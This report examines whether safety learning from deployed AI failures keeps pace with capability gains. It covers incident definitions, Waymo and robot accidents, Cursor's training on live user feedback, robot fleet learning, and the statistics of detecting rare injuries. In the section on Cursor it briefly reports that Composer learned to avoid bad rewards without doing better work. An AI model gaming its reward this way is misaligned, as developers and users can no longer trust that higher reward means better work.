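# Can lessons from deployed AI failures improve safety faster than capability?

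## What can be learned when a deployed AI system fails

AI systems now sort parcels, drive taxis, take notes at medical appointments and answer customers. Much of the information they produce is telemetry, which is data that a system records about its own operation and sends back. The developer, the organisation that builds and updates the system, can use some deployment data to make the system better at its tasks. This is capability data, and it includes records of failed grasps and corrected answers. Deployment also produces safety signals, which are data showing how the system causes harm or nearly does. Some of these are in the telemetry, and others are in injury logs, complaints and police reports. Developers often argue that wide use makes their systems safer as well as more capable. Whether safety improves as fast as capability depends on what people do after a failure.

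The organised study of failures in deployed AI systems is recent. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, opened in November 2020 and held just over 300 incidents two years later. By September 2026 the database had catalogued nearly 1,700. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a second large collection drawn from the news.

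On 24 May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that moves loads around a plant. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that an area it used to avoid now counted as "free", according to The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in an online accident registry. The vehicle set down a pallet of tile where she was working and pinned her against another. A coworker pressed the emergency stop, but it failed. She dislocated and fractured her hip. Nothing in the entry shows that the vehicle used machine learning, so it may not have been an AI system, but an AI system could fail in the same way and would raise the same questions about who can learn what from the accident.

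The developer could learn that the stop button was unreliable and that the software let someone open an area to pallets while people still worked there. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use (here the plant), could learn that a change of settings needs the same sign-off as a change to the machinery. Workers could learn which areas are open to pallets, if somebody tells them. The public, including every other plant with the same vehicle, learns only what is reported outside the plant, which in this case is an entry with one source and no established location. People might have learned nothing from telemetry alone, because the vehicle put its pallet where the program allowed, and a log of completed deliveries could well record this one as a success.

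### Incident, near miss, hazard and misuse

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the stages by which a risk turns into harm, and the pallet accident fits them well. A hazard is a condition of the system, in this case the newly freed area. It becomes a "situation" once people work in that area. If the worker had stepped clear in time, the event would have been a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harmful events. From here on, this report uses "AI incident" only for an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm to people, property or the environment.

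Misuse is harmful use of a working AI system by a person who intends the harm. Two entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database in September 2026 show how it differs from a failure. In one, an AI note-taker reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record, an error the developer can investigate. In the other, a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. Nothing suggests that the system misread a plate, so the lesson is about who may search the data and who checks the searches.

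The two main public definitions of an AI incident differ on near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which sets out the OECD's definition, describes an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses and conditions in which nothing has happened yet.

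The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents but defines them narrowly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. An event is a near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system broke the chain. An event in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed usually does not qualify.

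A Unitree H1 humanoid robot lashed out while it hung from a frame during tests in China, and engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone, according to heise online's *Malfunction*. Under the database's rule, this is near harm and therefore an incident, because people intervened from outside. The robot also wrecked equipment and brought down a crane, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), and that damage makes the event an incident under the OECD's rule. Without it, the database would still count the event as an incident, but the OECD would count it only as a hazard, because the engineers were endangered but not hurt.

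A harder case comes from San Francisco, where a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk in August 2026 and a driverless Waymo taxi stopped within 13 feet of her. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that her father says the car nearly ran her over, while Waymo says it would not have hit her. The OECD labels the event a "hazard" in *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) because nobody was injured. Under the database's rule, the classification depends on what kept the child safe. If the car braked as designed, the event probably does not count even as near harm, but if someone had to pull her clear, it is an incident. The best evidence of what kept her safe is probably in Waymo's logs.

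In practice, the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards is less clear than its definitions suggest. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort the news stories that feed the monitor, and that when articles about one event get different labels, the event gets the most common one. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) uses the label "incident" for cars that drove past stopped school buses, although no injuries had occurred, according to one of the machine-written explanations on the page. On the same page, some articles about a man who hid in a robotaxi's trunk are labelled "incident" and another is labelled "hazard". The distinction was also hard to apply in an early classification of 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, which counted 41 as harm, 15 as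 near misses and 44 as unclear. Totals from the two collections are therefore not comparable, and reporting laws use narrower definitions.

### Four ways to change a deployed system

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers fixed by training. In most products the model does not learn from an accident by itself, so somebody has to make a change.

To retrain a model after a failure, the developer collects examples of the failure together with the right response, adjusts the model's weights using those examples, and releases a new version. Retraining can correct many similar cases, including some that nobody listed. It can also make the model worse in other ways, so the developer has to test the new version broadly and not only on the original failure.

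A filter or rule checks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers use fast classifiers to screen inputs and outputs as they pass, and slower ones to re-examine whatever the fast ones flag. A warehouse equivalent might be a rule that halts a robot arm when a sensor detects a person within reach. Rules are quick to add and fairly easy to test, but they cover only the situations their designers thought of.

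The developer or deployer can also limit where, when or how fast the system operates, and deployers can often do this without waiting for the developer. Withdrawal takes the system out of use altogether, for good or until another fix is ready.

The best safety fix after a failure may have little to do with the model's capability. The AI Incident Database includes the death of a South Korean man at a produce distribution centre. He was inspecting a problem with an industrial robot's sensor when the robot misidentified him as a box of vegetables and crushed him. Retraining might make that error rarer, but cutting power to the arm whenever a person is within reach would probably have saved him despite the error.

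The options also differ in who bears the burden. After Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district asked the company to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons of school days. Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles and updated their software. The company loses rides if it limits its hours, but the limit takes effect at once, whereas a software update lets it keep earning while children near the buses remain at risk until the update is shown to work.

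### What "faster" could mean

People who disagree about whether safety learning keeps up with capability may be using different measures. One measure is the amount of data collected per day. Capability leads on this measure almost by definition, because every robot pick, mile driven or conversation can yield capability data, while only failures and near failures yield safety signals, and serious harm is rare. But the amount of data is a poor measure of learning, since a thousand similar failures may contain only one lesson. McGregor and colleagues introduced the term "variant" for a new event that involves the same system, the same causes and similar harm as a known one, partly because a single model can produce thousands of them.

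Another measure is loop time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to go from an event in use, through recording and diagnosis, to a deployed change that someone has shown to work. Waymo issued a software update for the school-bus problem on 17 November 2025 and said it had improved performance. The loop was still open, however, because at least three more violations followed in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025).

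"Faster" can also refer to how far harm falls for a given amount of exposure (miles, robot hours, picks or conversations). Commercial aviation is the standard example. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* credits in part to shared records of past accidents. Aviation achieved this with few crashes to study and investigations that can take a year or more, so it would score badly on data per day and loop time. A software company that patches daily could score well on both while its injury rate stays flat. Total harm can also rise while the rate falls. If a fleet halves its injuries per mile but drives four times as many miles, it injures twice as many people.

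Of these measures, data per day matters least to people who might be hurt. The claim that safety keeps pace with capability could be tested by looking at loop time and outcomes.

### The hopeful claim as a chain

The hopeful view is that deployment makes AI safer because failures teach. Spelled out, it needs each of the following to hold.

1. The failure leaves a trace. Some harms are too diffuse for any developer or deployer to detect, and others look like normal operation in the logs.
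2. Someone records it. Yan and colleagues, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people and not automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Bus-mounted cameras recorded the violations in Austin.
3. The people who could learn from the record may keep it and read it. Privacy rules and company boundaries can both get in the way.
4. Someone finds the cause. That takes technical logs and also organisational ones, such as who freed the area where the pallet came down, and why.
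5. The developer or deployer makes a fix.
6. The fix works. In the AI Incident Database the Austin case includes violations after software updates that were meant to end them.
7. Others learn of it. Wei and Heim find that independent incident databases often lack the information that safety learning requires.

If each of the seven links held 90% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and more than half of all failures would have at least some of their lessons lost. This figure is only an illustration, and real links are not independent. A death attracts investigators, reporters and lawyers, so it is likely to make it through most of the links. A near miss that embarrasses nobody tends to drop out at the second, so the lessons that come with the least harm are the most likely to be lost. Established high-risk industries collect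 near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Capability failures are easier to learn from than safety failures. When a robot fails to grasp a box, its own sensors can detect that the gripper is empty. A developer can retrain the robot on thousands of such failures without having to explain any of them or tell other companies about them, and can see from the next day's picks whether the retraining helped.

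### The argument over gradual release

Many developers say that the way to learn from failures is to release systems in stages. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and driverless-car companies do something similar by opening one city at a time. They argue that evaluations before release cover only the failures somebody anticipated, while real use brings attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that nobody foresaw. Sidhu and colleagues, who are not defending any company, say much the same. If some failures will surface only in use, it is better to meet them with a hundred vehicles than with ten thousand, and with a weaker system than a stronger one. Releasing in stages also gives regulators and deployers time to adapt. A developer that holds its system back until it looks finished may meet the same failures later, all at once.

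I think this argument is right about testing, but its supporters sometimes claim more evidence than they have.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that, according to Waymo's data, its robotaxis are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause serious-injury crashes. This does not show that lessons from deployment made the cars safe, since careful engineering before release could produce the same figures.

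Some of the critics' doubt comes from normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. If the theory is right, learning from many small failures will not rule out a large one. Wei and Heim apply the theory to general-purpose AI and conclude that reporting and other safeguards after release matter more, not that developers should stop releasing systems.

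The spread of deployed systems raises other doubts. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and is adding more, and its cars keep meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Maxwell, summarising a CNN investigation, describes disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A developer can fairly reply that release is meant to expose such problems, but each new city brings new ones, and the company decides how fast to expand. Most of the people involved in these incidents, such as children getting off a school bus, never agreed to take part. A staged release also offers little protection when the first failure of its kind is catastrophic.

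Much of this disagreement depends on whether developers confirm that their fixes work before they expand. Starting small limits the harm if a developer keeps its fleet at a hundred vehicles until it has shown that a fix works. But if it adds cities on a commercial schedule while known failures recur, later passengers and bystanders face a fault that was already found in the early stage.

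## How quickly deployment data improves capability

Cursor, an AI coding assistant, shows how quickly deployment data can improve capability when users' reactions go straight back to the developer. The company trains some of its models on how people respond to them. The product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but the figures below predate the change.

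### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Users accept or reject its suggestions as they work, so Cursor gets a huge amount of feedback without paying anyone for it.

Cursor turns each acceptance or rejection into a numerical reward and trains the model to raise the average. In a simplified example from Jackson and colleagues, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises its expected reward will therefore show a suggestion only when it estimates that p is above 25%.

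The training method, policy gradient, makes actions more likely if they earned high rewards and less likely if they earned low ones. It only works properly on actions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh data. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mostly that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

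Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on longer jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code while a programmer supervises. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training cycle. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all the model's weights.

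Cursor tests the new version before release, partly on CursorBench, a test suite with tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) reports that the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting data again. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

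Cursor also ran A/B tests, giving some users the new model while others kept the old one. With the new model, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also do not say how many cycles the gains took, so outsiders cannot work out how much the model improves in five hours.

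### What the five hours leave out

The five hours between Cursor's versions do not cover the full loop, because the cycle ends when a version passes its tests and goes live. The tests can show that the model has not become worse at the tasks they include, but not that it has stopped making a mistake a user complained about earlier that day.

The method also improves average performance far more readily than it fixes individual failures. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say training needs large batches to make progress. A mistake that annoys one user in ten will show up in every batch, but one that affects one in a million will barely change the weights, however serious it is. Rewards can also be misleading, and Composer learned to avoid bad ones without doing better work.

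Live use is only one source of Composer's ability. The Cursor Research Team built Composer 2 by taking an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and training it further, first on a large body of code and then on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Simulation works well for coding because one computer can reproduce another's environment almost exactly. Users are much harder to simulate, so live data is most useful for learning what people want.

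The five-hour figure appears to be the latest Cursor has published, but the company has since found a second use for its deployment data. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, it and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on data that included trillions of tokens from real exchanges between developers and coding agents. Data from live use can therefore improve a product within hours and then help train a successor months later.

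Cursor's pace is unusual for the industry. When Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain published Tab's figures, they wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a new model every few months. Even Cursor may slow down as its agents take on longer jobs. Users now respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but they may leave a more capable agent to work for several hours before checking the result. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

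### Where robots get their data

The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, trained it on about 300 billion tokens of text from the internet. Robot developers have no comparable public stock of data, as Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), so somebody has to record each example in the physical world.

One common way to collect training data for robots is teleoperation, in which a person remotely guides a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while the system records camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. A model is then trained to predict, from the images and joint positions at one moment, the next movement the person had the robot make. The recordings suit the robot's body well because they come from the robot itself. But each one requires a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands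 it, only a fraction of the data is useful.

Developers can also record people doing the work themselves. *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (贾, 2026), a China Youth Daily article, describes both methods at a training centre in Beijing, where more than a hundred robots practise household chores, parcel sorting and laboratory work. The centre has also sent over a hundred sets of recording equipment to homes and factories. Recording people is cheaper than teleoperation because it needs no robot, but the developer then has to translate human movements into ones a robot can make.

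Failures of deployed robots also provide training data. When a robot struggles at work, automated tools send the problem to the Beijing centre's data system. Staff analyse it and record new demonstrations aimed at that weakness, which are cleaned, labelled and checked for quality before any retraining. *F4R* (2026) describes collecting new human demonstrations for every failure as costly, inefficient and potentially unsafe. It instead rebuilds failures in simulation and retrains the robot there. On four real tasks, the retrained robot succeeded 90% of the time in conditions outside its training, 18.75 percentage points more than a robot trained by imitation on the same budget.

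### Why data is still scarce

Robot makers still say they are short of data, even though Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. 贾 estimates that the world has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of usable, high-quality data from real settings, compared with the roughly ten million that robots would need for a breakthrough like ChatGPT's. The Beijing centre can record up to 180,000 hours a year, so it would need more than 55 years to reach ten million by itself. China had over 70 such centres by June 2026, but a manager in Beijing says that much of the data on offer is unusable, and that 10,000 good hours may be worth more than a million repetitive ones.

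Some of the people who warn of a data shortage also sell data. In Lichtenberg's *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (2026), a co-founder of Dexory, which makes warehouse-scanning robots and sells the data they collect, says the industry lacks the data to train physical AI properly. The Beijing centre also supplies data to outside customers, and its ten-million-hour target is a guess about a future breakthrough. But whatever the target, eight hours of paid demonstration yield only eight hours of data, as the roboticist Ken Goldberg points out. A chatbot company can collect thousands of conversations in the time one operator takes to fold a pile of shirts.

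More deployed robots should ease the data shortage, but only if somebody can tell which of their attempts succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that training robots on their own attempts has worked best where success is easy to detect. Early projects in which robots collected their own data therefore concentrated on grasping. It is harder to tell whether a shirt is neatly folded, and a person may have to judge.

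### From a failed attempt to a new model

Under controlled conditions, a robot fleet can now learn from its own attempts within a working day. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), researchers at the robot maker AgiBot trained one model using 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes. A finished attempt became available for training in a median of 41 seconds, and an updated model typically reached a robot in 38 seconds. Learning took much longer. Each experiment ran for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data, while the average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95.

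Before the four-hour runs, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways for the robots to fail. During the runs, operators could also take over when a robot went wrong. The rapid loop therefore depended on months or years of preparation that its loop time does not include.

A larger experiment needed less help from operators. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table, but they did not show the robots what to do differently. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained more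 heavily on what the robots had done next.

This raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials on two robots that weren't used in training. People operating the robots remotely had a 75% success rate. The failures made a large difference. In a test with 16 training robots, the success rate was 86.7% with the search and 64.2% when the system drew on successful attempts at random. Training with only eight robots left the model worse than when it started.

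The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. A fault interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Each robot produced a labelled attempt about every four minutes, or around 24 a minute across the fleet. A person had to label each attempt, but only for whether the robot had completed the task. The operators also watched for danger, but the training included no measure of it, so the robots learned to pack phones more reliably but not necessarily to work more safely around people.

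Other experiments have produced smaller gains. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), robots raised their success rate on three tasks from 38.3% to 50% after retraining on their own attempts. The system adopts a new model only if it has improved at the skills it was trained for, so it comes closer than Cursor's cycle to confirming that a fix works before adopting it.

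A failure at a customer's factory will usually take longer to correct. The experimental robots repeated a few known tasks, with staff on hand to label attempts and clear up. In a factory, someone first has to notice the failure and get the data to the developer, who may then need new demonstrations. After retraining the model, the developer goes through the release steps that *Physical AI* lists, including replay tests, which run the new model on recorded situations, and a staged rollout. The whole process probably takes at least days, and often weeks, but robot companies rarely publish how long it takes them.

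### Robots at work in parcel centres and factories

Parcel sorting should be a good place for robots to learn, since the work is repetitive and high-volume. Humanoid robots at a China Post centre in Guangzhou sort up to 1,200 items an hour, according to OKDIARIO's *Humanoid robots are sorting China’s mail at 1,200 parcels per hour* (2026). The centre handles an average of 6.5 million items a day. If 1,200 is the rate for one robot, one running at full speed around the clock would sort less than half a percent of that volume.

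RobotEra says its parcel-sorting robots can collect training data as they work, eWeek reports in *China's Humanoid Robots Can Sort 1,200 Parcels an Hour*. Such data would be useful. The Beijing training centre still keeps a parcel-sorting area even though robots already do the job commercially, and a project manager there told 贾 that existing data does not cover enough kinds of parcel, such as soft packages, fresh vegetables and items with an unusual appearance. More data on ordinary boxes would do little to fill that gap.

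The American company Figure has published similar sorting speeds. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that its humanoids sorted more than 28,000 packages in 24 hours without a failure. In a separate ten-hour contest, a Figure robot sorted 12,732 packages and a human intern sorted 12,924, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. These company demonstrations measured how fast the robots worked. They didn't measure how fast the robots learned, and if the 24-hour run had no failures, it gave Figure none to learn from.

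*Autonomous Package Induction for a Global Parcel Carrier*, an older case study from Dexterity, another robot maker, describes a longer commercial deployment in which the company's robots had made over 2 million picks for a parcel carrier since April 2021. Dexterity says this experience improved its whole fleet. Cursor's Tab model handles that many requests in about seven minutes.

Walden Robotics has had robots on full production shifts since May 2026, loading machines, gathering parts and doing some assembly, as Stevens reports in *Data centers to factory floors* (2026). A co-founder says the robots learn continuously in deployment, which could mean a new model every night or every few months. A manufacturer deciding whether to rely on them would need to know how often the model is updated.

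### Capability loop times by sector

The times below cover different parts of the loop, so they aren't directly comparable. "Measured" means researchers timed a robot fleet during an experiment, though in one case AgiBot's own staff did the timing. "Company claim" covers figures and statements a company has published about its products or industry. None of the times covers the full period from a failure at a customer's site to a fix shown to work there.

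| Sector and system | What the time covers | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: Cursor Tab | Releasing a version and collecting data for the next update | 1.5–2 hours | Company claim (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Software: Cursor Composer | Collecting data, updating the model, testing and deploying | About 5 hours | Company claim (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Software: most other language models | Time between named releases | Every few months | Company claim about competitors (Jackson and colleagues) |
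| Experimental robots: 16-robot fleet | Finished attempt to availability for training | 41 seconds (median) | Measured (Wang and colleagues) |
| Experimental robots: 16-robot fleet | Updated model to robot | 38 seconds (median) | Measured (Wang and colleagues) |
| Experimental robots: 16-robot fleet | Full training run on new attempts | 4 hours | Measured (Wang and colleagues) |
| Experimental robots: 96-robot fleet | Full training run, including a one-hour break | Just under 8 hours | Measured (*Learning from Fleet Experience*) |
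| Parcel sorting: Dexterity | Production picks to better performance across the fleet | No figure | Company claim (Dexterity) |
| Factories: Walden Robotics | Learning during deployment | "Continuously" | Company claim (Stevens) |

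## Why evidence about harm accumulates slowly

The 96 robots that learned to pack phones improved within a working day because they produced about 24 labelled attempts a minute. Injuries are much rarer than failed attempts, so collecting the same amount of evidence about them takes far longer. For example, robots in a hypothetical warehouse fleet make 1 million picks a day. They fail on 2% of picks, for instance by dropping the item, and injure someone on one pick in 50 million.

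Expected harm is the rate of harm multiplied by exposure. The fleet makes 1,000,000 picks a day and causes one injury per 50,000,000 picks, so it should cause one injury every 50 days on average. It fails at 2% of picks, or 20,000 a day, so the developer should have about a million failed picks to study for every injury.

### How much small counts vary

One injury every 50 days is only an average. The usual model for events like these is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a steady rate. If μ is the expected number of events in some period, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

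P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Over 100 days the fleet should injure two people, so μ = 2. The formula gives a 14% chance of no injuries, 27% of one, 27% of two, 18% of three and 14% of four or more. A manager could easily see four injuries in one 100-day period and none in the next, although nothing about the robots had changed.

Counts of failed picks also vary, but much less in proportion than injury counts. A Poisson count typically varies by the square root of its expected value, which is about 141 for a day's 20,000 failed picks, or 0.7%, and about 2.7 for a year's 7.3 injuries, or 37%.

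In real warehouses, one faulty part can hurt several people, and the weeks before Christmas are more dangerous than a quiet February. Both make the counts vary more than the formula predicts, so the waiting times below are probably too short.

### How long it takes to see an injury rate halve

Suppose the developer releases an update that it hopes will halve the injury rate. When judging the result, the developer could declare success when nothing has changed or miss a real improvement. A common standard allows a 5% chance of the first mistake and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, which statisticians call 80% power.

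To meet that standard, the developer needs to observe this fleet long enough to expect about 20 injuries at the old rate, which takes 1,000 days, or two years and nine months. The developer could decide in advance to declare success if it sees 12 injuries or fewer. If the update did nothing, the chance of a count that low is about 4%. If the update halved the rate, the expected number is 10, and the chance of 12 or fewer is 79%.

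The fleet produces 20 failed picks in under 90 seconds. That is too short a period for judging an update, since the robots might all be handling the same kind of box, but a day would be enough.

Smaller improvements take longer to detect. Detecting a 20% cut in the injury rate would require about 144 expected injuries, which would take the fleet nearly 20 years to cause. In that time the developer could test thousands of changes to picking, because even a cut in the picking failure rate from 2% to 1.98% would be detectable in about three days.

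These figures also assume that the developer knows the old injury rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from its own records, it needs roughly five years of data from before the update and five from after.

### What an injury-free record shows

A new system may have no injuries on record. That limits how high its injury rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't mean the rate is zero.

If each pick has a chance p of injuring someone, the chance of n picks without an injury is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher p the chance would be below 5%. For small p, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

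After 50 injury-free days, or 50 million picks, the warehouse developer could say that its injury rate was below 3 in 50 million, which is three times the fleet's actual rate. To show that the rate was no higher than 1 in 50 million, it would need 150 million picks without an injury, which takes 150 days. A fleet whose rate was exactly 1 in 50 million would have a 5% chance of going 150 days without an injury, and a fleet ten times safer would have a 74% chance.

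Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators expect drug companies to apply the rule of three when a side effect did not appear in trials. If none of 3,000 patients had the reaction, the company can put the risk below 1 in 1,000. This can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule also depends on someone noticing and reporting the harm if it occurs, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

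### The RAND calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known use of this reasoning. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

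Even good driverless cars will sometimes kill people, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would need 11 billion miles for the same 95% confidence and 80% power as in the warehouse test, which would take the 100 cars 518 years. If the rate were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles. As cars get safer, they also have to drive further before anyone can estimate their death rate precisely, because they kill fewer people.

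Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo's school-bus recall alone included about 3,000 vehicles. On RAND's round-the-clock schedule, that many cars would drive 275 million miles in five months, but they would need about 17 years to drive 11 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's method, and similar calculations from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles without the bell curve, so the criticism doesn't affect that figure. It matters only a little for the 11 billion miles, because cars would cause about 100 deaths over that distance, but it matters more for smaller counts. For example, RAND's formula would give the warehouse developer a test of about 620 days, which would detect a real halving of injuries only about 58% of the time.

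Another response is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths, as Bishop (2016) suggested in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email to a system safety mailing list. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will have them too. On RAND's figures, about a million crash-free miles would show that the crash rate was no worse than for human drivers, and 100 cars could drive that in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the cars meet the same conditions, equally often, as the human drivers in the comparison. For example, a million miles on dry suburban roads would not show much about city traffic at night.

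Bishop's proposal also assumes that the number of deaths per crash is about the same whether a person or a computer is driving. If driverless cars avoided most minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian and hit them at full speed, their crash record would make them look safer than they were.

### Updates restart the count

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same while the evidence comes in. But developers keep changing their systems, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

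Suppose the warehouse developer releases a new version every 30 days. At the old injury rate, a version would injure an average of 0.6 people before the next release and have a 55% chance of injuring no one. That chance would be 74% for a version that halved the rate and 30% for one that doubled it. A month without injuries is therefore very weak evidence about whether the latest update made the robots safer or more dangerous. Monthly releases don't cause this problem for picking, because the developer can compare two versions' picking performance within a day.

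The developer can pool its records across versions. After 1,000 days it might be able to show that injuries had fallen, but not which of the 33 updates was responsible, or whether one update had increased injuries and another had offset the increase.

It may be better to leave the parts that protect people unchanged. If a separate circuit cuts power to the arm whenever someone is within reach, and the update changes only how the robot grips boxes, most of the old evidence about the circuit still applies. The developer would still have to check that the new version did not trigger the circuit more often, for example because the arm now reached further into the aisle.

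### Growth shortens the wait but not the list of injured people

A growing warehouse fleet can injure more people even as each pick becomes safer. If the fleet doubles every year, the developer has to halve the injury rate every year to keep the number of injuries constant.

A larger fleet produces evidence faster. At 4 million picks a day, the developer could detect a halved injury rate in 250 days instead of 1,000. But whatever the fleet's size, the test has to run long enough for 20 injuries to be expected at the old rate. About 10 people will be hurt during the test if the update works, and about 20 if it doesn't.

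This weakens one part of the case for releasing systems in stages. A small first stage can expose common failures, but a pilot with a tenth of the warehouse robots would produce one injury every 500 days, and detecting that the injury rate had halved would take 27 years. A developer that expands after an uneventful pilot has learned almost nothing about rare injuries, even if it was careful and honest.

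### The near-miss shortcut

Near misses seem to offer a way to shorten the wait. If the fleet has 300 near misses for every injury, it has six a day. If somebody records them all, the developer can expect 20 in under four days, which is enough to find out whether an update has halved their rate.

The developer can conclude that injuries have also halved only by assuming that there are still 300 near misses per injury after the update. A larger ratio makes the test faster, but the test is evidence about injuries only if the ratio stays the same.

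The figure of 300 comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers have since drawn this ratio as a triangle or pyramid with the major injury at the top.

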